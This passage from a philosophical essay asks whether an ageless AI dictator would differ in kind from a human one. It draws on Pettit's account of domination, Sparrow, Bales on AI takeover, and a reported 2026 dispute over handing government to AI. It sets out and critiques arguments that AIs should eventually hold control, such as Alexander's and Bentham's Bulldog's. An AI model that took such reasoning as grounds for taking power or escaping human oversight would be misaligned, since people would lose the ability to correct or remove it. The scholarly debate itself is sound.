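# Whether an Immortal AI Dictator Would Differ in Kind from a Human One

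## What is being compared: human dictators and artificial ones

"Immortal dictator" is Elon Musk's phrase for an artificial intelligence (AI) that has taken control of humanity and cannot die. He used it in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine released in April 2018. "At least when there's an evil dictator, that human is going to die," he said in the film, as quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*. An AI would live forever, he said, and people would then have "an immortal dictator, from which we could never escape".

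The remark makes two claims. The first is that an AI could be a dictator in the same sense as Stalin or Pinochet. The second is that its immortality would make it worse than human dictators, or different from them. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks machines are only ever tools that humans use may still fear a human tyrant whom medicine has stopped from ageing. Someone else may think an AI could easily be a dictator but regard its lifespan as a detail, since forty years under one ruler is already most of an adult life.

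One dictatorship can be worse than another without differing in kind. Eighty years of dictatorship are worse than forty, other things being equal, but they may just be more of the same. Musk's claim that we could "never escape" an AI dictator is stronger, and it depends on the assumption that a dictator's death is the escape that matters, although human dictators also fall to coups and uprisings. "Ageless" is a safer word than "immortal", because an AI does not age but people could still destroy the machines it runs on.

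The question became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* defended putting AIs that reliably serve human interests in positions of control. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called handing government to AI a bad idea, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

Musk moved straight on to extinction, which is a separate danger. He compared humanity to an anthill in the path of a road, which the builders flatten without bearing the ants any ill will. An AI that wiped out humanity would not be a dictator, because it would have nobody left to rule. In *Into the darkness?*, the political philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) says he does not know how real the threat to human survival is, but he worries that even if humanity does survive, AI will be "a means of endless tyranny".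 The tyrants he has in mind are mostly human: technology oligarchs with vast stores of personal data, and the far-right politicians he expects to win office with their help. So the fear of endless tyranny is also a fear about human rulers who use AI.

### Ruling, ruling by means of AI, and advising

Journalists who covered the film disagreed about who Musk's dictator was. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, took him to mean that whoever develops a superintelligence could take over the world and become the immortal dictator, which would make the dictator a person or a company. In UK Tech News' *Elon Musk warns AI could become an 'immortal dictator'* (2018), the dictator is an AI that authoritarian governments build and that outlasts every human leader and party. The longer quotation in Live Science gives both readings some support. Musk first said that one company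 or a small group could use such a system to take over the world, then described the AI itself as what would never die.

An artificial ruler is an AI system that itself makes the final decisions of government, meaning those that nobody else in the state can overrule. If a human gives the orders and machines carry them out, the human is the ruler, however much of the work the machines do. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), an essay on autocrats and AI, reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that autonomous AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. That would greatly change who does the state's work, but it would not by itself make an AI the ruler, since the people who issued the instruction could presumably withdraw it.

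An AI that advises is even further from ruling. Amodei's reply to his critics, which NDTV Profit printed at length, depends on this distinction. He wants AI to help citizens decide, for instance by gathering their opinions and looking for compromises, while humans keep making the political decisions. He also does not count automating particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as AI "running the world".

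These distinctions blur in practice. Suppose a president has spent ten years signing whatever an AI recommends without reading it. The president rules on paper, but who actually rules depends on whether the ministries and the army would obey if the president rejected a recommendation. If they would, the AI is still an adviser, though an alarmingly influential one. If they would carry out the AI's plan anyway, the AI rules the country.

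It can also be hard to separate a ruler from the ruler's instruments. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* opens with a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about Murdas, a paranoid robot king who extends himself mechanically throughout his capital, until king and kingdom are one machine and no subordinate remains to betray him. The question of where the ruler stops and the state begins makes sense for every human dictator so far, but it makes little sense for Murdas.

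### Dictatorship and accountability

Dictatorship here means rule by one agent or a small group whom the ruled can neither hold to account nor lawfully remove. The definition leaves out Musk's "evil" for a historical reason. Márquez argues in *Ancient Tyranny and Modern Dictatorship* that the classical Greeks understood tyranny mainly through the ruler's character. The modern idea of dictatorship grew out of a Roman framework concerned with the ruler's authority and what made it legitimate. The early Roman dictator was an emergency magistrate who usually resigned once the emergency had passed.

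The choice between the two ideas matters for AI because they classify a benevolent AI ruler differently. On the Greek view, a virtuous sole ruler is a king rather than a tyrant, so a benevolent AI that ruled alone would not be a tyrant. On the modern view it would still be a dictator, because the term describes a ruler's position, whatever its character.

Political scientists today mostly define dictatorship by what it lacks. Milan Svolik, for example, counts as a dictatorship any country that fails to elect its legislature and executive in free and competitive elections. In *Autocracy*, Anderson, Brownlee and Clarke (2021) quote this definition and object that definitions like it include every country that falls a little short of democracy. They point out that one such election-based rule once classified Botswana as authoritarian. Their own definition requires that a single group monopolise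 control of the state and that other groups have no routine way to share in executive power or to replace it. They deliberately leave out ideology, legitimacy and the amount of repression.

So a mild dictator is a dictator on either approach. Neither approach requires a human ruler, although the political scientists were obviously thinking of human ones. The definition above stays close to Anderson and colleagues' second condition, that there is no regular way to replace those in power, and adds that they are not accountable.

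The most useful definition of accountability for this comparison comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union. It treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, from a ruined reputation to dismissal or a criminal penalty. The forum need not punish anyone, but consequences must be possible, or the actor is only providing information.

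People might expect a well-designed artificial ruler to be transparent and to consult its citizens, but neither is accountability in this sense. An AI that published its full reasoning for every decision would be transparent, but Bovens argues that this is not enough, because transparency does not necessarily bring scrutiny by any particular forum. An AI that asked every citizen's opinion before it acted would be consulting them, but accountability comes after a decision, when somebody can say that it was wrong and make the decider face consequences. An AI that did either might govern far better than most human governments do, but it would still be a dictator if nobody could call it to account or vote it out.

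### Difference in degree and difference in kind

The philosopher Mortimer Adler gives the standard definitions in *Intellect* (reissued in 2020). Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, and in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether. A warm bath and a cold one differ in degree. A lake in July and the same lake frozen in January appear to differ in kind, since a person can walk across it only when it is frozen.

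If applied carelessly, the idea makes the question about dictators trivial. An AI has no blood and no mother, so it differs in kind from every human, but that difference is irrelevant to dictatorship. The philosopher Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, noticed the problem in an earlier book of Adler's. By his definition, she wrote, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and every physical object differs in kind from every other just because it is in a different place. She proposed restricting which properties count.

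The comparison is best limited to a dictatorship's working parts, meaning the features that explain how it holds, changes hands or ends. The ruler is an agent, with aims and the ability to act on them, and has power for which nobody can call it to account. Rulers depend on essential supporters, the soldiers, officials and others whose cooperation keeps them in place. Rulers sometimes lose office, and supreme power then passes to a successor. Regimes vary in how permanent they are, and in whether the ruled consented to them or kept some means of removing them. Putting an AI in the ruler's place makes a difference in kind if it removes one of these parts or adds a new one, for example by ending succession altogether, if that is possible. If it only makes a part stronger or weaker, for example by doubling the size of the secret police, the difference is one of degree.

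Economos also suspected that differences in kind depend on the model one brings to the things compared. The same is true of a list of working parts, since anyone who leaves succession off the list will not notice if succession disappears. The list used here at least follows what people dispute when they argue about dictators.

Ice and water differ in kind, but only because of an underlying difference in degree, in how much their molecules move. Adler calls such a difference in kind "superficial", and reserves "radical" for one that no underlying difference in degree explains. A ruler could similarly replace soldiers with machines a tenth at a time. Each step would change only the number of soldiers, but after the last step there would be none left who might mutiny. Under the test of working parts, this would still be a difference in kind, because the part is gone, however gradually it was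 removed. A stricter reader could insist on a radical difference. But Adler could not name one in nature below the level of human beings that he trusted to survive scrutiny, so the strict standard nearly settles the question before anyone has looked at a dictatorship.

### Five cases

Replacing a human dictator with an artificial one can change three things at once: what kind of thing the ruler is, whether it ages, and whether it needs human helpers. If artificial rule turns out to be harder to escape, comparing the two rulers won't show which of these differences is responsible, so this section uses five cases to separate them.

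| Case | Ruler | Does the ruler age? | Does the ruler need human helpers? | Can the ruled lawfully remove the ruler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortal human with human staff | Human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ageless human with human staff | Human | No | Yes | No |
| Mortal human with an automated state | Human | Yes | Hardly any | No |
| Artificial ruler with an automated state | AI | No | Hardly any | No |
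| AI office-holder whom people can remove | AI | No | Either way | Yes |

Every dictator in history has been a mortal human with human staff, so this is the only case with any data. The ageless human is the same dictator after some medical breakthrough, with the same generals and informers. Comparing the two isolates the effect of ageing. If Musk's point is about death, it should apply in full to the ageless human, and it doesn't depend on the dictator being an AI.

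In an automated state, machines do the work of soldiers, officials and most workers. A human who rules one will still die, but has few people to fear until then. In an essay that Platformer quotes, Amodei argues that autocracies today need humans to carry out their orders, that humans often balk at some level of cruelty, and that an autocracy run on AI would not have that limit. His argument applies even if the autocrat is human. The table lists "hardly any" helpers rather than none because AI systems will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen*, although it also mentions one prominent researcher who expected them to become fully autonomous soon.

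The artificial ruler is ageless, has an automated state, and is a machine. If it has a feature that neither the ageless human nor the human with an automated state has, that feature might come from its being a machine. It might equally come from the combination of agelessness and automation, since a ruler who will not die and whom no general can overthrow may be secure in a way that neither protection alone provides. To tell these explanations apart, we have to compare the artificial ruler with an ageless human who has an automated state. Any difference that remains comes from the artificial ruler's being a machine.

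The list includes the AI office-holder because it is not a dictator. Alexander's version in *Against Against Handover* is "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model. A constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president, and it stands against human candidates in an ordinary election. To be removable, it would also have to face the next election and leave if it lost. Under those conditions, it would be made of the same material as the artificial ruler and be just as ageless, but it would answer to the people it governs. Someone who objects to the artificial ruler but not to President Claude is objecting to dictatorship, while someone who objects equally to both is objecting to machines in government and needs an argument that does not rest on the word "dictator".

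## Unaccountable power: the argument that it does not matter what the ruler is

A person with no particular quarrel with machines can still object to an artificial ruler, simply because it would be a dictator. The argument is short:

1. Dictatorship is wrong because the people who live under it are subject to a power they cannot check.
2. An artificial ruler would hold a power that the people under it could not check.
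3. So its rule would be wrong for the same reason, however well it governed.

None of these steps depends on what the ruler is made of, how long it lasts or whether it means well. If the argument is sound, an artificial ruler is another dictator, and its agelessness at most lets it rule longer. Hardly anyone disputes that an artificial ruler would hold unchecked power, since an AI that voters could dismiss would be an ordinary office-holder. The disagreement is about why dictatorship is wrong. Many people object to dictators because of the terrible things they do. If that is the only objection, a dictator that reliably did good things would be nothing to worry about.

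### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued since the 1990s that unchecked power is bad in itself. He takes the idea from ancient Rome, where being free meant having no master. In an interview with Persuasion, he explained it with a Roman example of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave may do as he pleases, but only because the master lets him, and the master could change his mind. The Romans therefore counted the slave as unfree. In another interview, Prospect's *Just freedom*, Pettit said that free people do not live under someone else's power, "even if that other person is really nice to you".

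Pettit (2026) calls the slave's condition domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, he writes that an agent dominates a person when it has the power to interfere in that person's choices at will, or nearly so. Interfering includes blocking an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. An employer who can sack workers for their political opinions dominates them in this sense, even if they speak freely at election time because the employer happens not to mind. Trivial powers count for little, since Pettit is concerned with power over "basic liberties", such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs. His rough test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

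A person can be dominated even by someone who wishes them well. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's account, even if Torvald were wholly well disposed towards her and regretted having this power, she would still depend on his will until the law changed.

Governments interfere with everybody through taxes and criminal law, so Pettit also has to explain how any state avoids dominating its citizens. He answers that the citizens control it together. A constitution can guarantee the right to leave. General laws and independent courts stop officials from singling people out. Elections limit which laws a government can choose, and so does the freedom to challenge its decisions in court, in the press and on the streets. When these protections work, a woman who finds a new prison going up behind her house has reason to think it was tough luck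 rather than the ill will of the people in charge. The protections all limit what a ruler can do, and the ruler's good character is not one of them, so the account is easy to extend to a ruler that is not a person.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, made the extension. He started from a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1970, that if humans were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, have mostly tried to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, because the pets of kind owners are still pets and a benevolent dictator "is still a dictator". It would not help if the AI asked people what they wanted before it acted. A government has to be "hostage to reason", he writes, so that citizens can check it when its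 reasons fail to convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it, and the usual assumption about a superintelligence is that it could defeat any attempt. (Whether a machine is the sort of thing that can dominate anyone is a separate question.)

### The dispute of November 2026

A political version of the same argument was in the news in late November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were attacking the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources said this view was common inside Anthropic. According to a summary of her report in Yeni Şafak, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees close to Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should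 hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Mills also cited an old product slide, made public in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Anthropic disputed the portrayal. According to NDTV Profit, a spokesperson said that Amodei has repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told Axios that the idea of a handover was a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, although not everyone there thought it was good.

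Amodei replied the same day that, since the Greeks and Romans, advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions than democracy can make. He doubted the promise, but said that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for more efficient government or greater safety. He wrote that the same reasoning "applies word for word against governance by AI". Like the kindly master example, his reply accepts for the sake of argument that the ruler is good and rejects his rule anyway. Amodei's values are not quite Pettit's, though, because self-determination means that people run their own affairs, while non-domination means that they are at nobody's mercy.

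Two of Amodei's rivals had already spoken against giving up human control to AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wanted a technology that would give all humans "greater agency and empowerment", according to Common Dreams. Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch". His other comments suggest he meant that people would be right to refuse such an offer, though the remark itself is only about whether they would accept it.

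Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, also opposes rule by AI, but for a different reason than Amodei. He cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth. Because he objects to a ruler that isn't human, his argument applies equally to an AI that voters could dismiss and one they could not. Unlike Amodei's, it isn't an argument against dictatorship, since it doesn't apply to human dictators.

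Some critics doubted that Amodei had been consistent. He predicted in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders", and in February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. They are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem, because the first was a prediction and the second sounds more like letting AI do particular jobs than letting it govern. Castro (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two.

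Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises a better objection. If AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build it, and nobody has voted on that. The piece also quotes him on the "constitution" that Anthropic writes to shape Claude's character. In February he said representative governments might one day have input into it, but that he would not give them any today "because the legislative process is so slow". In November he said efficiency must never outweigh legitimacy. His February remark was about a document for a company's product, which is very different from governing a country. But if Claude's successors did come to govern, that document would matter more than most countries' constitutions.

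The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's statement consistent with his other public statements. He argues that most AI companies have no better solution than a handover, which they know people do not want, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody will work something out. He calls this "The Plan is No Plan". He considers a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in charge by using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others. The proposal would require a limit on how fast AI progresses, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

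The statistician Will Fithian made a similar complaint about Wang, who had called for "meaningfully different actions" without naming any or offering to slow Meta down. Neither complaint weakens the claim that an artificial ruler would be a dictator, but both suggest that companies whose leaders accept the claim may still install one, because nobody has worked out how to stay in control of what these companies are building.

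### The state as a service provider

Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends handoverism, the view that human interests may be well served by putting aligned AIs, meaning ones that reliably pursue what is good for people, in positions of control. He says critics confuse this with successionism, the belief that AIs should take over even at the expense of human interests, which he thinks is very bad. He suspects that handover sounds worse than it is because people have a nationalist picture of government, in which the leader should be one of their own. On the liberal picture, the state exists to help individuals pursue their own aims by providing services such as public order and redistribution. Cities will use robots to collect rubbish if robots do it more cleanly and safely than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislating differently if robots turn out to be better at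 it. He adds that nearly everyone's idea of a good future includes robot servants, and that a president is supposed to be a public servant.

He then asks readers to imagine a 2028 ballot listing JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Claude 10, a perfectly aligned AI. Claude 10 cannot lie and wants nothing for itself. It is brave and kind, it asks for advice where it is weak, and its policies are closer to the reader's views than any other candidate's. The natural response is to suspect a trick, as in a fable where the perfect servant turns out to be a monster. Alexander replies that machines need not share human failings, just as an industrial cutting machine makes straighter edges than any carpenter.

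He also considers the harm of rejecting Claude 10. Bad politicians cause deaths and leave people in poverty, and he thinks that fifty more years of politics getting worse at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation. This weakens the case for rejecting Claude 10 out of fear of dictatorship, because the human candidates carry that risk too.

The comparison with rubbish collection depends on the ability to change providers, which Alexander does not emphasize. A household can switch phone companies and a city can dismiss its rubbish contractor, but states are harder to get away from. Pettit discusses the philosopher Niko Kolodny's point that it is almost impossible to live outside the jurisdiction of any state. Pettit regards this as a historical fact about a world full of states, for which no particular state is to blame, provided that it lets its citizens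 leave. People who emigrate at least get a different government, but they would have nowhere to go if one artificial ruler governed the whole world.

Alexander could reply that citizens have never been able to leave their state easily, and that states provide services anyway. That's true, and it is why being able to vote a government out matters so much. Voting gives citizens the kind of control that customers have when they can switch companies. A provider that commands the police and that people can neither leave nor dismiss is a ruler, even if its service is good.

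President Claude passes this test, provided that voters can replace it at the next election and courts can strike down its orders in the meantime. A follower of Pettit could consistently vote for it, and would object only if it cancelled the 2032 election. The objection would hold even if polls showed that Claude was certain to win. Someone who sees the state only as a service provider would find it harder to say what was wrong, since the service would continue as before. The two views therefore lead to the same judgment about the case Alexander describes, but to different judgments about a cancelled election, which he does not describe.

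The ability to remove President Claude would have to be real. If the soldiers are also AIs, someone has to be sure they would enforce an election result that went against it. Alexander imagines future elections in which human politicians use AI to produce propaganda of superhuman quality. It would be hard to call an AI president accountable if it won this way, and Pettit counts deception as a form of interference. But an honest AI that kept winning because it governed well would be no more a dictator than a popular human leader is.

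Another of Alexander's proposals is even further from dictatorship, because no single AI would rule anyone. Each citizen would train a personal AI to negotiate and vote as that citizen would with thousands of hours to spare, and could override it at any time. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes a similar, earlier suggestion by the physicist César Hidalgo.

### If the ruler is reliably good

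Human masters lose their tempers, fall into debt and die, leaving their slaves to heirs who may be crueller. Anyone who hears the story of the kindly master knows this, so it is hard to tell how much of the story's force comes from the master's power and how much from the risk that he will become cruel. Pettit separates these two worries. The worry about interference shrinks as interference becomes less likely, but Pettit thinks the worry about being under someone's power at all remains however small the probability gets. Human masters always raise both worries, so a perfectly reliable AI would be the first ruler to raise only the worry about power.

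Sparrow considers an AI that is guaranteed never to act against humanity's interests, because it will never want to. He concludes that people would still live at its mercy, since it could harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this case pushes intuitions about freedom to their limits. They would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design ruled out ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence. He also points out that trying would be risky, because the machine's fixed idea of what is good for people might turn out to differ from their own.

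Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies by applying Sparrow's argument to God instead of the AI. God, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne defines him, is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. He could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people who want to be free should hope that God does not exist. Many people who care about freedom hope the opposite, and Luck argues that they must reject some step in Sparrow's reasoning. Luck also notes that God cannot want to do evil, and that philosophers do not usually conclude from this that he is not an agent. Perhaps an AI could also be incapable of unfriendly desires and still be an agent.

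A determined follower of Pettit can accept the conclusion about God. But Luck's comparison tends to hide an important difference. God is good by definition, while people would believe an AI was good because engineers had tried to make it so and their tests suggested they had succeeded. If the tests were wrong, the people who had put the AI in power could not take that power back. Some of the worry about probability therefore remains for any AI that people might really build, and keeping some check on it is a sensible precaution even for those who don't care about domination as such.

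Luck quotes a passage from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* that seems to support the opposite view. In it, Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the kind of republic he recommends. Luck allows that this may be a rhetorical flourish. Even if Pettit meant it seriously, he was asking who could run a state with all of his checks in place, and incorruptible officials under those checks are very different from an incorruptible ruler without them.

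Another question is whose idea of goodness the ruler follows. Under Pettit's 1997 definition, as quoted by Sparrow, power is arbitrary unless it has to track people's interests "according to their own judgements". Suppose an AI bans mountaineering because climbers die, and it is right that most of them would be happier doing something else. It has acted for their good, but by its own judgement rather than theirs. The ban is minor compared with what human dictators have done. The kindly master argument shows that the climbers are less free than they would be under a government they could vote out. It is much less clear whether that loss is serious under a ruler who really was reliable. No slave ever had such a master, so the example of the slave cannot settle the question.

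### When the stakes are very large

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, takes the objection about benevolent dictators seriously but argues that another consideration outweighs it. The essay is a guest post on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group where its author was a visiting scholar. It proposes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people, as well as cleverer and faster. These AIs should keep reflecting on moral questions and change their minds when they meet good arguments.

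Bentham's Bulldog would not do this yet, and would first require strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly pursuing other aims. The AIs would also need stable preferences and real ability in philosophy, perhaps as judged by professional philosophers. They would have to build a record of good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company, and then spend a period advising humans who still made the decisions.

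In the central argument, Bentham's Bulldog claims that almost all the conscious beings who will ever exist may be digital, and that humans have a poor record of caring about minds unlike their own. The essay cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, but warns against taking the figure literally. If AIs are more likely than people to count those minds' interests, then handing power to AIs would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say. Taking away one person's vote would be justified if it prevented a war that wiped out a continent, so by the same reasoning the handover should be justified, even if having a vote is valuable in itself.

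The conclusion follows only if three uncertain claims are true: digital minds can fare well or badly, AIs are better than humans at working out what is good for them, and humans who kept control would be unwilling to take good advice from the same AIs. Bentham's Bulldog argues for each, citing for example how rarely people act on inconvenient moral advice, but much of the case rests on admitted guesses.

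The essay does not discuss this, but if enough future happiness would justify an AI that nobody could remove, the same arithmetic would justify a human dictator who could deliver that future just as reliably. Bentham's Bulldog would presumably answer that no human could. That may well be right, but then it matters that the ruler is an AI only because an AI is more likely to achieve those results. So Amodei and Bentham's Bulldog agree, in a way, that it does not matter in itself what the ruler is. They disagree about whether anything can outweigh unaccountable power. Amodei says "never", while Bentham's Bulldog thinks galaxies full of happy beings could.

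Bentham's Bulldog also offers analogies to make losing control seem less strange. People already hand power to elected representatives, they do not let children vote, and nobody thinks the public should vote on which cancer treatments to develop. But voters can remove representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse treatment, whereas an artificial ruler would offer no such escape.

Not every version of the proposal would put people under a dictator. One route the essay favours is to give political rights to digital minds, which would soon outnumber humans. Humans would then be a small minority of the electorate, which might be unpleasant for them, but they would not be ruled by one agent or a small group. The arrangement would come close to such rule, however, if most voters were copies of a single AI that always voted the same way.

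Another suggestion is a deal in which humans keep full control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. People would still govern themselves if the AIs could not go back on the deal, and most would probably not mind having no say over distant galaxies. But if the AIs could cancel it whenever they liked, people would be in the same position as the workers whose employer lets them speak freely at election time.

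### What democracy is for

In a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. Lechterman starts from these figures and asks what supporters would be giving up. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI that knows what citizens want but follows its own judgement about justice and the common good. He then applies the main defences of democracy to it.

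Some philosophers value democracy only because it tends to produce better results, such as peace and respect for human rights, than other systems do. That view gives them no reason to prefer democracy to an algocrat that would produce even better results. Lechterman thinks that if an algocrat could reliably do so, they would have to regard handing power to it as a moral obligation.

Others value democracy because it treats people as equals. Giving a king or an aristocrat more power implies that some people are worth more than others. But the algocrat is not a member of society, and it wouldn't live in luxury or expect deference. Lechterman suspects the argument from equality may also fail against it.

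Kolodny's theory poses a problem for the claim that the ruler's nature makes no difference. In his 2023 book, as Pettit reports it, he argues that the real wrong is subordination, which means ranking as another person's inferior. Only individual human beings can subordinate anyone, and Kolodny says it would be a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. He still objects to unaccountable states, because a state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". But an artificial ruler with an automated state might involve hardly any other people. Anyone who objects to dictatorship because it subordinates people should then find an artificial ruler less objectionable than a human one, unless the engineers who looked after it became a new ruling class. Pettit's theory gives the opposite result, because he thinks that companies and states can dominate people,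 just as individuals can. The argument that it does not matter what the ruler is therefore works only if domination, rather than inferiority, is the main thing wrong with dictatorship.

Lechterman finds more promise in self-determination, the value Amodei appealed to. People who take part in governing can see their society as partly their own work. Under the algocrat, people might get everything they wanted and still feel like strangers in a world somebody else had made. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, and thinks many people would give up self-determination for a large enough reduction in injustice. But the objection applies to both human and artificial dictators, since neither leaves ordinary people any part in governing.

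Popular support would not settle the matter either. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among the governed that those in power have a right to it. Good performance does not guarantee this belief. Social media companies gave people far more ways to publish and organise, and the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules. An algocrat might face the same hostility, however benevolent, or it might be as welcome as the survey suggests. But people can believe that a ruler has a right to power even when they have no control over it, and Pettit would say that such a ruler dominates them even if they have never noticed.

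In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several things that people might lose if AI systems seized power. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Power over someone can be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their agreement and for their benefit. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build decent lives for themselves, for instance because the AI has taken the land and resources they need. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

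Domination would exist under either a human or an artificial dictator. Incapacitation might too, depending on how the dictator ruled, though a gentle one might cause none. But only an artificial dictator would disenfranchise humanity as Bales defines the term, because under a human dictator a human being still decides where civilisation goes, even if on a whim.

Replacing a human dictator with an artificial one might make no practical difference to most subjects. A peasant under Stalin had no more influence over the course of history than a peasant under an artificial ruler would have. Whether the peasant loses anything when the last human decision-maker is gone depends on whether having a human in charge, even a dictator, is worth something. That question is closer to Moore's objection than to Pettit's.

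## Whether a machine can dominate people and be held responsible

A hurricane can destroy a town whose residents have no control over it, but nobody would call it a dictator. Someone who thinks of AI as complicated machinery might say the same of an artificial ruler. It could help or harm people, but it could no more be their master than the weather could. If that is right, the story of the kindly master does not apply to machines. Human and artificial dictators would then differ in kind, because dictatorship requires a ruler who is an agent, and the artificial one would not be.

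This objection assumes that only agents can dominate people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and most of his allies agree, and they hold that an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Weather and disease make people vulnerable, but they dominate people only metaphorically. So the objection depends on whether an AI could be an agent.

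### Agents that are not human

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for agency. An agent has states that serve as beliefs by representing how things are, and states that serve as goals by representing how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions, while a hurricane meets none. An AI government would also meet all three if it forecast a drought, aimed to keep the reservoirs a quarter full and cut off the farmers' water in March.

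List's conditions don't include consciousness, which he discusses separately as something that might give an AI a stronger moral status. Someone who thinks real beliefs require an inner life will therefore reject his account of machines, but will then have trouble explaining how companies and states can be agents, since they have no inner life either. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, over and above their members, because treating them as agents helps explain what they do. If nobody can explain an organisation's behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to it, List thinks we should provisionally accept that it has them. Scholars of the Cold War, for example, often model the United States and the Soviet Union as two strategic players, each with its own aims. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't count as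 an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. But a company might get its agency from the managers and clerks inside it, whereas an AI has no members to get it from. List acknowledges this difference and replies that agency can arise in several kinds of material. Companies show that an agent need not be a human being, but not that an agent could exist with no humans inside it. Animals are better evidence for that, since biologists routinely explain animals' behaviour by their goals.

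Pettit also requires that a dominator know it has the means to interfere. A neighbour who has forgotten that he holds your only door key can't lock you out at will. Likewise, an AI that could cut off a hospital's electricity but had no representation of this fact would not dominate the patients. An artificial ruler would almost certainly meet this condition, because it would need to know what its police can do in order to govern with them.

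*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this tradition to AI, quotes Pettit's 1996 view that unjust interference involves "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". The AI that cut off the farmers' water meets this condition if having goals and acting on them is enough for intention, but it may not if intention requires something more.

Even if the sceptics are right that no AI is an agent, people could still be under an AI's power in a way that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms set the workload and cut the hours of anyone who falls behind, and where workers typically cannot contest these decisions. Some philosophers, including Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, think that social structures can dominate people even where no particular agent does. Pettit's side replies that structures only give power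 to agents, who then dominate others. On that view, whoever owns the warehouse dominates the workers.

Even if an AI is not an agent, it differs from a natural force such as the weather, because people build AI systems, put them in charge and decide whether anyone may appeal. A sceptic who denies that an AI is an agent has to say either that the system itself dominates people, as a structure, or that some humans use it to dominate others. The second answer shifts the question of responsibility to the builders.

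### Being placed below another person

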